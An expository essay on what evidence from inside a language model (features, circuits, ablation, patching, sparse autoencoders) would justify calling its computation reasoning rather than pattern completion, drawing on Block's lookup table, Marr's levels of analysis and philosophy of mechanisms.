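# When Evidence from Inside a Model Justifies Saying That It Reasons

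## What is at issue when a model is said to reason?

Large language models are neural networks that produce text. The best of them now answer questions, write software and prove theorems, and people have long disputed whether they reason when they do so. For most of that dispute, both sides argued from the models' answers and mistakes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead study the computation inside a trained network. They identify parts of it that a person can name, alter them and watch how the output changes. The question is which findings of this kind would justify calling the computation reasoning rather than pattern completion.

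### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After "To be or not to", most of the probability should go to "be". A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

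What the network computes depends on its weights, often many billions of numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. During pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that came next in passages from an enormous body of text. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the result as a capable completion engine that cannot yet hold a conversation reliably. Developers therefore train it further on sample exchanges and human rankings of its answers.

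Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions: in "The student chose the class because it was easy", it can carry information about "class" to the position of "it". A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, and the running total at a position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer, leaving out some rescaling, as

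$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once that layer's attention has added its share. Because the whole thing is a sum, researchers can ask what each component contributed to it. That is a large part of why transformers lend themselves to this sort of study.

A forward pass is one run of the network, from input to next-token prediction, with no intermediate text. Because the number of layers is fixed, a forward pass can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence. A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, a practice known as chain of thought. Each written token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the model can use the text as a scratchpad. Millière and Buckner note that this makes it possible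 to solve problems with many serial steps that no single forward pass can solve.

But the scratchpad is a poor guide to the computation. Millière and Buckner also cite experiments in which the logical validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right, and others in which training on invalid or nonsensical steps gave better results. So a neat derivation in the output does not establish that the network reached its answer that way. A network that outputs only an answer could still have carried out several steps in its vectors during one pass.

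### Parts that researchers can name and change

Those vectors are thousands of numbers long, and reading them entry by entry reveals little. A single unit, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated concepts. One hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues treat as useful but unproven, is that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, with the directions overlapping slightly.

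A feature is a direction in the activations that corresponds to something a person can name. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that this feature becomes active for the phrase "the colored bridge in SF", for mentions of the bridge in other languages and for pictures of it, and that it reaches its highest values only when the bridge is present.

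Researchers find features like this one with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild an activation vector $h$ from a few entries in a very large dictionary of directions. Its training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

Here $z$ lists how active each dictionary entry is, and $D$ turns that list back into a vector. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries at once. The entries start without labels, so people or other language models name each one from the passages that activate it most strongly. This is how one direction among millions came to be called "Golden Gate Bridge".

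A sparse autoencoder describes what a vector contains at one place in the network, while a transcoder describes what an MLP layer does to that vector. The transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output from its input through a small number of active features. One feature, for instance, might turn on when the input represents Michael Jordan and add "basketball" to the output.

A circuit is a set of features or components that work together to produce a behaviour. One well-understood circuit handles repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, it raises the probability of C. In Barez and colleagues' account of a small two-layer transformer, one attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position holding C also contains information about the B before it. A later head, working at the second B, attends to the position with that information and raises the probability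 of the token found there. The circuit works whatever tokens A, B and C are.

To study how larger models respond to particular prompts, researchers draw attribution graphs. The nodes are active features, and each connection is an estimate of how much one feature contributed to another as the model computed its output. A graph for "The keys to the cabinet" might run from a feature for plural subjects to the prediction "are". These graphs describe a simplified replacement for the network, so researchers need to check them against the network itself.

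The same unfinished sentence can illustrate the remaining tools. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from the activations, here whether the subject is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it, because the information could have no effect on later computation.

To find out whether the network uses it, researchers intervene. Ablation removes an internal state. Millière and Buckner report an experiment in which erasing number information from the activations damaged the model's ability to match verbs to subjects. Steering amplifies a feature: with the bridge feature held at ten times its normal maximum, Beckmann and Queloz relate, a question about the model's physical form produced the reply "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." Patching replaces a state with the corresponding one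 from another run. A researcher could take the state that carries number from a run on "The key to the cabinet", insert it into the run on "The keys to the cabinet", and see whether "is" overtakes "are". The usual measure of the effect is

$$s = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]}))$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output on input $x$, the brackets mark the run in which the state of components $S$ has been swapped for $\tilde h$, and $M$ is a score such as the margin by which the network favours "are" over "is". If the swap changes nothing, $s$ is zero.

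### What would count as reasoning

None of these tools comes with a definition of reasoning. Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* (2025) defines it as "the process of drawing conclusions by generating inferences from observations", which is broad enough to cover people and machines but doesn't specify what counts as an inference. A working definition that can be applied in experiments is that reasoning means reaching a conclusion from given information by steps that depend on the content of that information. Suppose the input states that Ana is older than Ben and Ben is older than Cleo. A system that reasons in this sense identifies Ana as the oldest by combining the two statements, and if someone reverses both statements, the same steps lead to Cleo. An experimenter can change a premise, or the internal state that represents it, and check whether the later steps change accordingly.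 Many theories of inference require more than this.

Pattern completion, by contrast, produces the likely continuation from stored or surface regularities, without computing the steps that connect premises to conclusion. For example, a model can complete "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" because the phrase is common, without working out anything about curiosity or cats.

These cases are easy because they sit at the ends of a range. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models span a hierarchy of mechanisms. At the bottom are training passages stored verbatim and counts of common word sequences, then come rules of thumb that exploit shallow correlations, and at the top are compact circuits that capture a principle behind many separate facts. Several of these can operate in one model, even on one task. The repeated-sequence circuit falls in the middle and is harder to classify. Its output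 depends on the context, and it applies to combinations of tokens that never occurred in training, as a rule would. But it tracks only the resemblance between one string and an earlier one. It seems right to class it as pattern completion, since a repeated string is a surface regularity, though the circuit is considerably more general than a stored phrase. If the contrast between pattern completion and reasoning is one of degree in this way, "does the model reason?" is too coarse a question. It is more useful to ask which mechanism handled a given task and how much it contributed to connecting the premises to the conclusion.

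The popular argument that a language model cannot reason because it only predicts the next token commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. It leaves out the later training, which optimises models for more than prediction. More importantly, the objective that shaped a system is not a full description of what the system does. Next-token prediction determines how the network is scored during pretraining, but not what method it uses to earn a good score. For some texts, such as the last line of a worked sum, computing the answer is a very good method. Still, the fact that a task would reward reasoning does not prove that training produced any, because a simpler method may have scored nearly as well.

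### Block's lookup table

The classic reason for not judging the method by its results is a thought experiment in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block was arguing against the view that intelligence, or at least the conversational kind, is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. Only finitely many strings of sentences are short enough for a person to type in an hour. Block imagines a large and clever team that goes through them all and records every string in which one party's contributions make sense. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue this way for the full hour.

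The machine gives a sensible reply to whatever the interrogator types, yet it "has the intelligence of a toaster", as Block puts it. The wit and good judgment in the replies belong to the programmers. Block compares the machine to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The play is excellent, but it is no evidence of the player's own skill. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

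Block allows that Martians with an internal design very different from that of people could be intelligent, and claims only that some kinds of processing rule out intelligence. Block does not say what the right kind would be, beyond a remark about "richness" and perhaps the application of abstract principles. So the argument gives a reason to examine a system's internal processing but no test for judging it.

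Not everyone accepts even that much. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour counts against it, not its internal processes. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, challenges the assumption that programmers must compose the table's replies. If cognitive science one day yields a program that models a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert that program into the table, which would be an optimised version of it. Anyone who grants mental states to the original program should grant them to the table too, so nobody can dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand.

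That may well be enough to defend the claim that the table is intelligent. It does less to show that the table reasons in the working sense, because in McDermott's story the procedure went through the steps from question to answer while it was building the table, and the conversation involves only retrieval. Two systems could therefore give the same replies while only one of them was working anything out at the time, and an interrogator who saw only the replies could not tell which.

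Real models are limited in size, unlike Block's machine. Block considers the objection that such a machine would be too large to exist, and estimates that there are about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words, that perhaps $10^{15}$ of them make sense (a number Block calls utterly arbitrary), and that an hour of conversation contains a hundred. The machine would then need $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the argument needs only a logically possible machine, because it targets a claim about the concept of intelligence. But the objection is decisive when the question is about actual networks. McDermott cites two responses that use it. The philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot hold that behaviour can still be a satisfactory test in the actual world, where no such table exists. Dowe and Hájek would require a program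 to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress what it contains about the world.

The constraint also applies to much simpler tasks than conversation. There are close to $10^{20}$ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers. A model with a trillion weights of sixteen bits each holds $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, so it cannot contain a table of all their sums, and if it adds such numbers reliably it must be computing something. It could store the hundred sums of single digits and combine them, roughly as schoolchildren do. Some of the answer would then come from memory, and the combining would be the part that matters for reasoning. Existing models are not literal lookup tables. Millière and Buckner point out that they memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text absent from their training data.

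Size rules out the lookup table but little else. Block imagined a smaller hybrid that combines a modest store of conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines that picks out keywords and turns them into questions. A user who mentioned a frightened father might be asked, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The modern counterpart is what Millière and Buckner call interpolation, in which a model predicts well for inputs that resemble its training examples and unreliably for others. Interpolation is the serious alternative to reasoning, and ordinary testing has trouble distinguishing the two. Barez and colleagues observe that two models with the same input–output behaviour can run radically different computations, one using features that generalise and the other using brittle shortcuts. Test questions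 also leak into training data, which inflates scores without any reasoning.

### Failed benchmarks and finished proofs

If a model interpolates between familiar examples, its performance should drop sharply on problems that differ from them. In 2024 and 2025 several researchers looked for this drop. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark from researchers at Apple, generated new versions of grade-school word problems by changing names and numbers, and models did worse on them. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 Apple paper, used puzzles whose difficulty can be raised step by step, and accuracy collapsed past a certain point. Millière and Buckner mention a smaller example, in which models that solved advanced mathematics could still fail on variations of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

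One of the Apple puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from peg to peg. A tower of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so fifteen disks already need 32,767. Interconnects objected that the models could not output enough tokens to write down a solution to the larger versions, and a failure of that kind reflects the length of the answer. Interconnects also argued more generally that individual failures cannot prove a capacity absent, but success on small, contained problems can show that it exists. People fail in comparable ways, and nobody concludes that they never reason. Millière and Buckner cite the finding that people more readily accept an invalid argument when they find its conclusion believable.

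Still, the failures were evidence about the models that had them. A method that works from the structure of a word problem should give the same answer whatever the characters are called, so a drop in accuracy after a change of names suggests that the models were answering some of those problems in another way. The failures could not establish a permanent limit on what language models can do.

By the autumn of 2026 that leap was no longer possible. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The conjecture concerns two quantities computed from an $n \times n$ table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are the same except that the permanent has no minus signs. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that circuits of additions and multiplications can compute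 the determinant in a number of operations polynomial in $n$, and that the conjecture says no such circuits can do the same for the permanent. Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent needs at least $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$ operations, and OpenAI's gives $\exp(\Omega(\log^{5/4} n))$. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial but are far below the roughly $2^n$ operations of the best known method. The Chinese journalist 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's paper also comes with a formal proof. The two arguments share some ideas but differ at key points.

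The problem had been open since the late 1970s, so the training data contained no finished proof to recall. The results show that systems built on language models can produce long, valid, original arguments. They are much weaker evidence about how the systems do it. A Lean check establishes that each line of the proof follows from what came before, and a proof found by luck would also pass.

Such results also don't come from a single forward pass. For another mathematical result that autumn, a proof that the equations of fluid flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity in finite time, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once for about 88 hours, according to The Next Web. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* adds that the paper and Lean code that followed make a narrower claim than the announcement did. An effort on that scale lets the agents write down and try many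 ideas and discard most of them. The inference may happen mainly in the written text, with each pass contributing a plausible next move, or single passes may already work out consequences several steps deep. Blind trial and error can't explain the result, because the number of possible proofs explodes just as the number of Block's conversations does, so something in the network must be steering the search towards moves worth trying. The finished proof doesn't show whether the network does that by computing what follows from what or by matching the situation to moves that worked in similar-looking proofs.

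## At what level of description would reasoning be found?

Working out what follows from some premises and matching them to familiar cases are different methods that can give the same answers. It therefore matters which kind of description of a network would include its method. The usual framework for sorting such descriptions comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. In *Vision* (1982), Marr argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

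### The cash register

The computational level covers what a device computes and why. A cash register adds, and Marr derives this from what shoppers expect. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which goods are rung up should not change the total, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Buying something and returning it should cost nothing overall. Addition meets all these conditions. Marr calls it a theorem that they define addition, though strictly a few other operations also meet them, none of which would suit a shop. The argument holds regardless of how the numbers are written.

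The algorithmic level describes how the device represents its inputs and outputs and the procedure it uses to get from one to the other. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some information explicit and obscures the rest. Powers of ten are obvious in Arabic numerals and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is difficult in Roman numerals. Cash registers usually work with decimal digits and carry when a column exceeds nine.

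The implementation level covers the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the cash register's transistors. Marr's odder example is an unbeatable tic-tac-toe machine made of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set.

### One sum, two methods

Take 47 + 38. In column addition, each digit of the answer depends on the two digits above it and on the carry from the column to its right:

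$$s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{a_i + b_i + c_i}{10} \right\rfloor$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the digits in column $i$, counting from the right. $s_i$ is the digit to write down, and $c_i$ is the carry into the column, which is zero for the rightmost column. In the units column, 7 + 8 = 15, so the procedure writes 5 and carries 1. In the tens column, 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 85.

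Counting up needs no columns. It starts at 47 and adds one, 38 times: 48, 49, 50 and so on until 85. The two methods agree on every pair of whole numbers, but what happens in between is quite different. Column addition takes two steps for this sum and ten for a pair of ten-digit numbers, whereas counting takes 38 steps here and could take billions. A person who forgets the carry gets 75, and a person who loses count gets something like 84 or 86. An experimenter who could reach inside would find a carry to erase in one case, and in the other only a running total to push up or down. A machine that had stored "47 + 38 = 85" would have no intermediate values to change. (Whether a language model adds in any of these ways is a matter for experiment.)

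Mistakes can sometimes distinguish the methods when correct answers don't. Marr thought that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits, and had learned this first-hand. In 1976, he and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm for how the brain gets depth from the two eyes' images. Tests of human perception convinced them that the brain does not use it. The tests favoured a second algorithm, which they published in 1979. Their account of what the brain was computing stayed the same.

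*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to language models and describes a similar case. GPT-4, a 2023 model, had to say how many letters were in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29. A procedure that only counted would do about equally well on both. GPT-4 probably did better on 30 because that number occurs more often in text. Researchers had predicted this kind of effect from the training objective, which rewards probable continuations. The errors are good evidence that something besides counting shaped GPT-4's answers, but they don't show whether the model also did some counting.

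### Why the claim is mainly about the algorithm

Reasoning in the working sense consists of steps. A computational-level description pairs premises with conclusions and leaves out the steps between them. Block's table could supply the same pairs, so correct answers alone, however many, do not establish that a system reasoned. Even when the system is too small to hold such a table, several different methods could usually have produced its answers.

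A list of the units that were active while a network added 47 and 38 would not show how it did the addition. Any method would take in those two numbers and put out 85, so the list would probably include units for all three numbers whichever method the network used. It wouldn't specify what the other units stand for, or which of them had to change before others could. What the network is made of doesn't settle the question either, if a child and a cash register can follow the same procedure.

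Both descriptions omit the algorithm, which is what the intermediate states represent and how each leads to the next. To say that a system reasoned its way to "Ana is the oldest" is to say that it had states that represented the two comparisons and that a later step combined them.

Psychologists have long cited certain human abilities as evidence that the mind manipulates symbols by rules. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that much of this evidence has lost its force, because neural networks now behave in similar ways. Symbolic theories could still be right about what people compute even if they are wrong about how they compute it. Inferring an algorithm from behaviour is therefore no safer for people than for models, and the human case doesn't provide a behavioural test that everyone already trusts.

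The computational and implementation levels still matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) states that mechanisms can realise inferences, but that an inference requires a logical relation between premise and conclusion, not merely a causal one. Only a computational-level account specifies what follows from what, and hence which steps would be good ones. Marr compared studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight from feathers alone, without aerodynamics. The implementation level matters because it rules out some algorithms. For example, a thirty-layer network that added one per layer could not get from 47 to 85 in a single forward pass, because that would take 38 layers.

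### Where interpretability experiments fit

Researchers disagree about which of Marr's levels interpretability research addresses. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) holds that it targets the algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues place circuits, patching and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level, alongside brain scans and recordings from neurons, and assign methods that infer processes from behaviour to the algorithmic level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count only the matrix multiplications and the chips that carry them out as implementation, and note that people already know essentially everything about both.

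This dispute is probably largely about labels. An earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), listed four levels, including one between the algorithm and the hardware at which the algorithm "is committed to particular mechanisms". In a network that carried digits when adding, the carrying rule would be the algorithm, a feature for the carry and the attention heads that move it would be the mechanisms, and the chips would be the hardware. Researchers alter mechanisms in interpretability experiments and draw conclusions about algorithms from the results.

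That step from mechanism to algorithm can go wrong. Marr advised "extreme caution" in inferring algorithms from findings about neurons, especially for anyone without a clear idea of what information the system needs to represent. Also, two models that use different circuits for the same task may still be following the same algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that circuits are not unique, and defines an implementation as a set of circuits that share one interpretation.

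### What belongs to a mechanism

Philosophers of science have spent about twenty-five years studying what a mechanism is and how scientists identify its parts. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define a mechanism as entities (the parts) and activities (what the parts do), organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a heap of parts. A watch keeps time only when its pieces are arranged in one of a few ways, whereas its weight is the same in any arrangement.

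The repeated-sequence circuit, which completes A B C A B with C, fits this definition well. Its entities are the copying head, the searching head and the states they read and write, and its activities are copying and searching. The order of these activities is part of the organisation, because the searching head can use only what the copying head has already written.

A description can predict a system's behaviour very well without explaining how the system produces it. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) draws on the philosopher Carl Craver's distinction between explanatory models and phenomenal models, which capture reliable relationships between inputs and outputs without specifying what produces them. "Accuracy falls as the numbers get longer" is a phenomenal model of a network's arithmetic. It may be true and useful, but it doesn't specify whether the network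 carries digits when it adds.

In 2007, Craver proposed mutual manipulability as a test for whether something is a working part of a mechanism or is merely present. Let $S$ be the whole system and $\psi$ its behaviour, and let $X$ be a candidate part and $\phi$ what that part does. $X$'s activity belongs to the mechanism if $X$ is part of $S$, some change to $\phi$ changes $\psi$, and some change to $\psi$ changes $\phi$.

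Critics, among them Baumgartner and Gebharter, objected that this makes no sense as a pair of causal experiments. A whole does not cause its own parts to do things, and nobody can change a whole while leaving all its parts as they were. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply that experimenters do not push on the whole. They set up its starting conditions, $\psi_{\text{in}}$, and measure the part and the result, $\psi_{\text{out}}$. What the experiments test is whether the part lies on the causal path between them:

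$$\psi_{\text{in}} \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow \phi \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow \psi_{\text{out}}$$

Their example is a roundworm that backs up when touched on the head, and the candidate part is a touch-sensitive neuron. Researchers can run the same experiments on the searching attention head in the repeated-sequence circuit.

| Experiment | Roundworm | Repeated-sequence circuit |
|---|---|---|
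| Start the behaviour and record the part | Tap the head and check that the neuron fires as the worm backs up | Input A B C A B and check that the head attends to C, which it should not do after A D C A B |
| Start the behaviour and block the part | Silence the neuron, tap the head and see whether the worm still backs up | Input A B C A B, ablate the head and see whether the probability of C falls |
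| Drive the part directly | Stimulate the neuron and see whether the worm backs up | Input A D C A B, patch in the head's output from the other run and see whether the probability of C rises |

Craver and colleagues add a matching requirement. The activity that the experimenter blocks or drives must be of the same kind as the activity that occurs naturally, and in roughly the same range. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron. It doesn't follow that the neuron's firing is part of a mechanism by which brushing kills neurons, because brushing never produces firing that extreme. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment on a language model has the same weakness, because researchers held a feature at ten times its normal maximum. The experiment showed that the feature can take over the output, but not what it does at ordinary strengths. Patching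 in a state from an ordinary run gives better evidence, since the network produced that state itself.

A negative result is harder to interpret. Networks, like organisms, can have redundancy, so ablating a genuine part may change nothing. Craver offers mutual manipulability as a sufficient but not a necessary condition. A part that fails in both directions can be called irrelevant, but if it passes in only one, its relevance remains undecided.

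The searching head could pass all of these tests without the circuit counting as reasoning, since the circuit would still be completing a repeated string. Mutual manipulability identifies which parts contribute to the circuit's behavior, but a separate argument is needed to show that this behavior amounts to combining premises.

### From a sketch to the actual mechanism

A mechanism sketch is an incomplete mechanistic explanation that covers its gaps with black boxes or filler terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "activate", "cause" and "inhibitor" as examples of such terms. "Infers" and "reasons" are often used the same way in descriptions of language models. A diagram with an arrow from the premises to a box called "inference", and another from the box to the conclusion, is a sketch because it doesn't show how the model gets from the premises to the conclusion.

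A how-possibly account describes parts and activities that would produce a system's behaviour if the system had them. Column addition and counting up are both how-possibly accounts of any system that adds correctly. A how-actually account describes the parts that actually produce the behaviour, accurately enough for the purpose at hand. Only evidence about the system's internal states can show that a how-possibly account is also a how-actually account. Adding detail can't show this, because even a detailed account of carrying is false of a system that counts.

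Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this difference into a standard for neural networks. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate states match the model's as well:

$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{at every layer } i$$

where $x_i$ is the model's activation at layer $i$, and $s_i$ is what the explanation predicts for that layer, over some specified range of inputs. Column addition is behaviourally faithful to a network that adds by counting, but not explanatorily faithful to it. A formal theory called causal abstraction makes a similar comparison by matching interventions on an algorithm with interventions on the network.

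They then define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations with four properties. The explanations must be model-level, meaning they concern the network itself and not the surrounding system of prompts, tools and repeated runs. They must be ontic, meaning they refer to things really present in the network and not to convenient fictions that help people predict it. They must be causal-mechanistic, meaning they trace the process from input to output without gaps, which a correlation or a statement of purpose would not do. And they must be falsifiable, meaning an experiment could contradict them.

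This describes well what evidence for reasoning in a forward pass would have to look like. It also shows that such evidence would miss any inference that takes place in the written text between passes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that model-level explanations may be insufficient for systems that run a model in a loop. They also concede that their whole approach rests on explanatory optimism, their conjecture that people can understand most or all of what matters in a network's computation. They offer no proof of it. If a network reached sound conclusions using concepts that no person could grasp, a search for nameable intermediates would find nothing, and it would be wrong to conclude that the network had not reasoned.

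### Why the experiments need philosophy

So far the philosophy has mainly supplied standards of evidence. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that it can also change which experiments researchers run. Their best example is about belief. Researchers had trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and one team titled its paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the probes generalised badly, and that a state that carries information counts as a belief only if the system uses it to guide its behaviour appropriately. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets to address the generalisation problem, and used interventions to check that the states affected the output in the right way.

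"Reasoning" needs the same treatment, since no one can test for it until someone has specified what would count. Interpretability researchers could arguably do this themselves, and Williams and colleagues agree that some already do. But they think that philosophical training and knowledge of earlier debates keep researchers from reinventing old distinctions.

They also defend behavioural studies, which interpretability researchers tend to regard as second best. Studying behaviour shows what needs explaining, and well-chosen edge cases can reveal signs of a particular algorithm, much as the miscounted letters do. A behavioural test that looks for characteristic failures differs from a benchmark score.

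### Networks that don't divide neatly

There are reasons to doubt that a network has distinct levels and parts, as all this assumes. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and they cite researchers who advocate neural networks as models of the mind and hold that much human behaviour may have no functional explanation. When asked whether the levels are really independent, Marr himself answered "Not really", since the algorithm depends on the hardware as well as the task. It is also unclear which parts a network has. When researchers change the settings of a sparse autoencoder, one feature can split into several narrower ones, and they have no principled way to choose between the resulting lists.

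The literature on mechanisms partly answers this question. A mechanism's components need not sit in one place or match the visible boundaries of objects, so a computation spread over many neurons can be a mechanism. Levels of mechanism are relative to a particular behaviour, and one mechanism can contain others. The mechanism by which a neuron fires, for example, includes the opening and closing of its ion channels. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop looking for the "One True Decomposition" of a network and judge each decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

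That is in tension with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that a model has a unique ideal explanation, which others approximate. The disagreement may matter less for the question of reasoning than it seems to. If one analysis of a network that carries finds a single feature for "carry" and another finds five, for different pairs of digits, both can be right. The disagreement does matter if two decompositions support different algorithms for the same behaviour, one that combines the premises and one that doesn't. Accepting both decompositions then doesn't settle whether the model combines the premises, and answering that requires an experiment in which the two algorithms would give different results.

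A bolder reply is that a high-level description can be correct whatever the underlying mechanism. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) takes this view of linguistic theory, which it regards as valid and real on its own terms even when its relation to the underlying mechanisms is unclear. One could similarly argue that "it reasons" describes a real pattern if a model's conclusions reliably follow from its premises. But that pattern is in what the model concludes, and a system that retrieved every conclusion from storage would show it too. In the working sense, "it reasons" is a claim about the steps that lead to the conclusions, so it can't be as independent of the mechanism as this reply suggests.

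The evidence on how far real networks divide into separable parts is uneven. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that circuit researchers have studied individual circuits much more than how smaller circuits combine. Yet a claim about reasoning chiefly requires evidence that the parts combine. Someone could find a reliable feature for each of two premises and still not know whether anything in the network puts them together.

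### The functionalist objection

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. On this view, a network reasons if it has states that play the roles of premise, intermediate result and conclusion, no matter which attention head did what. Asking for a part-by-part mechanism can therefore seem like a mistake.

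Most of this is right, and it is compatible with placing reasoning at the algorithmic level. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing claims of consciousness in AI, equates Marr's algorithmic level with what it calls the computational functional level, and assigns a system's intrinsic causal structure to a separate level within implementation. Some theories of consciousness may need that further level, but reasoning in the working sense does not. If it did, the child and the cash register could not be doing the same sum in the same way.

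A system either has a state that plays a given causal role or it doesn't. If a network carries a 1 when it adds 47 and 38, removing that 1 should change its answer from 85 to 75. To test this, an experimenter has to find the state that represents the 1, whether it occupies one unit or is spread over ten thousand. A functionalist doesn't need to list the parts and can say only that some state depends on the units column and alters the tens digit. That description is coarser than a complete circuit, but it is detailed enough to support a claim about the algorithm.

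## Does a feature that is active during reasoning show reasoning?

A state that represents a carried 1 has a specific function in one kind of sum. Researchers interested in reasoning more generally have looked for features that are active whenever a model reasons. They usually run two collections of text through a model, one of reasoning, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, and one of ordinary prose. They use a sparse autoencoder to identify the features active in each, and call the features that are much more active on the first collection "reasoning features".

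Worked solutions differ from ordinary prose in more than their reasoning. They also contain more numbers, more formal phrasing and many more sentences that start with "Wait" or "Let's". A feature for the word "wait" would be much more active on worked solutions than on ordinary prose, so comparing the two can only identify candidates for reasoning features.

Researchers usually name such features based on the passages where they are most active. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, labelled one feature of a small DeepSeek model "Reasoning Monitor" because it was strongly active in passages like "Wait, let's see". Some researchers are more cautious. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes one feature for mathematical symbols and, more tentatively, another for words such as "think" and "remember", without claiming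 that either causes reasoning.

### Amplifying, swapping and suppressing features

Some of the best positive evidence comes from Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a model that writes long reasoning traces before its answers. By comparing traces of this kind with textbook-style solutions to the same problems, they chose ten words typical of thinking aloud. They then gave each of 65,536 features a ReasonScore:

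$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu(i, R)}{\sum_j \mu(j, R)}\,H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu(i, \neg R)}{\sum_j \mu(j, \neg R)}$$

Here $\mu(i, R)$ is the average activation of feature $i$ from two tokens before any of the ten words to three tokens after, and $\mu(i, \neg R)$ is its average everywhere else. $H_i$ is highest when the feature responds equally to all ten words, so a feature that responds to only one word scores badly. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly $H_i$ affects the score. Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 top-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

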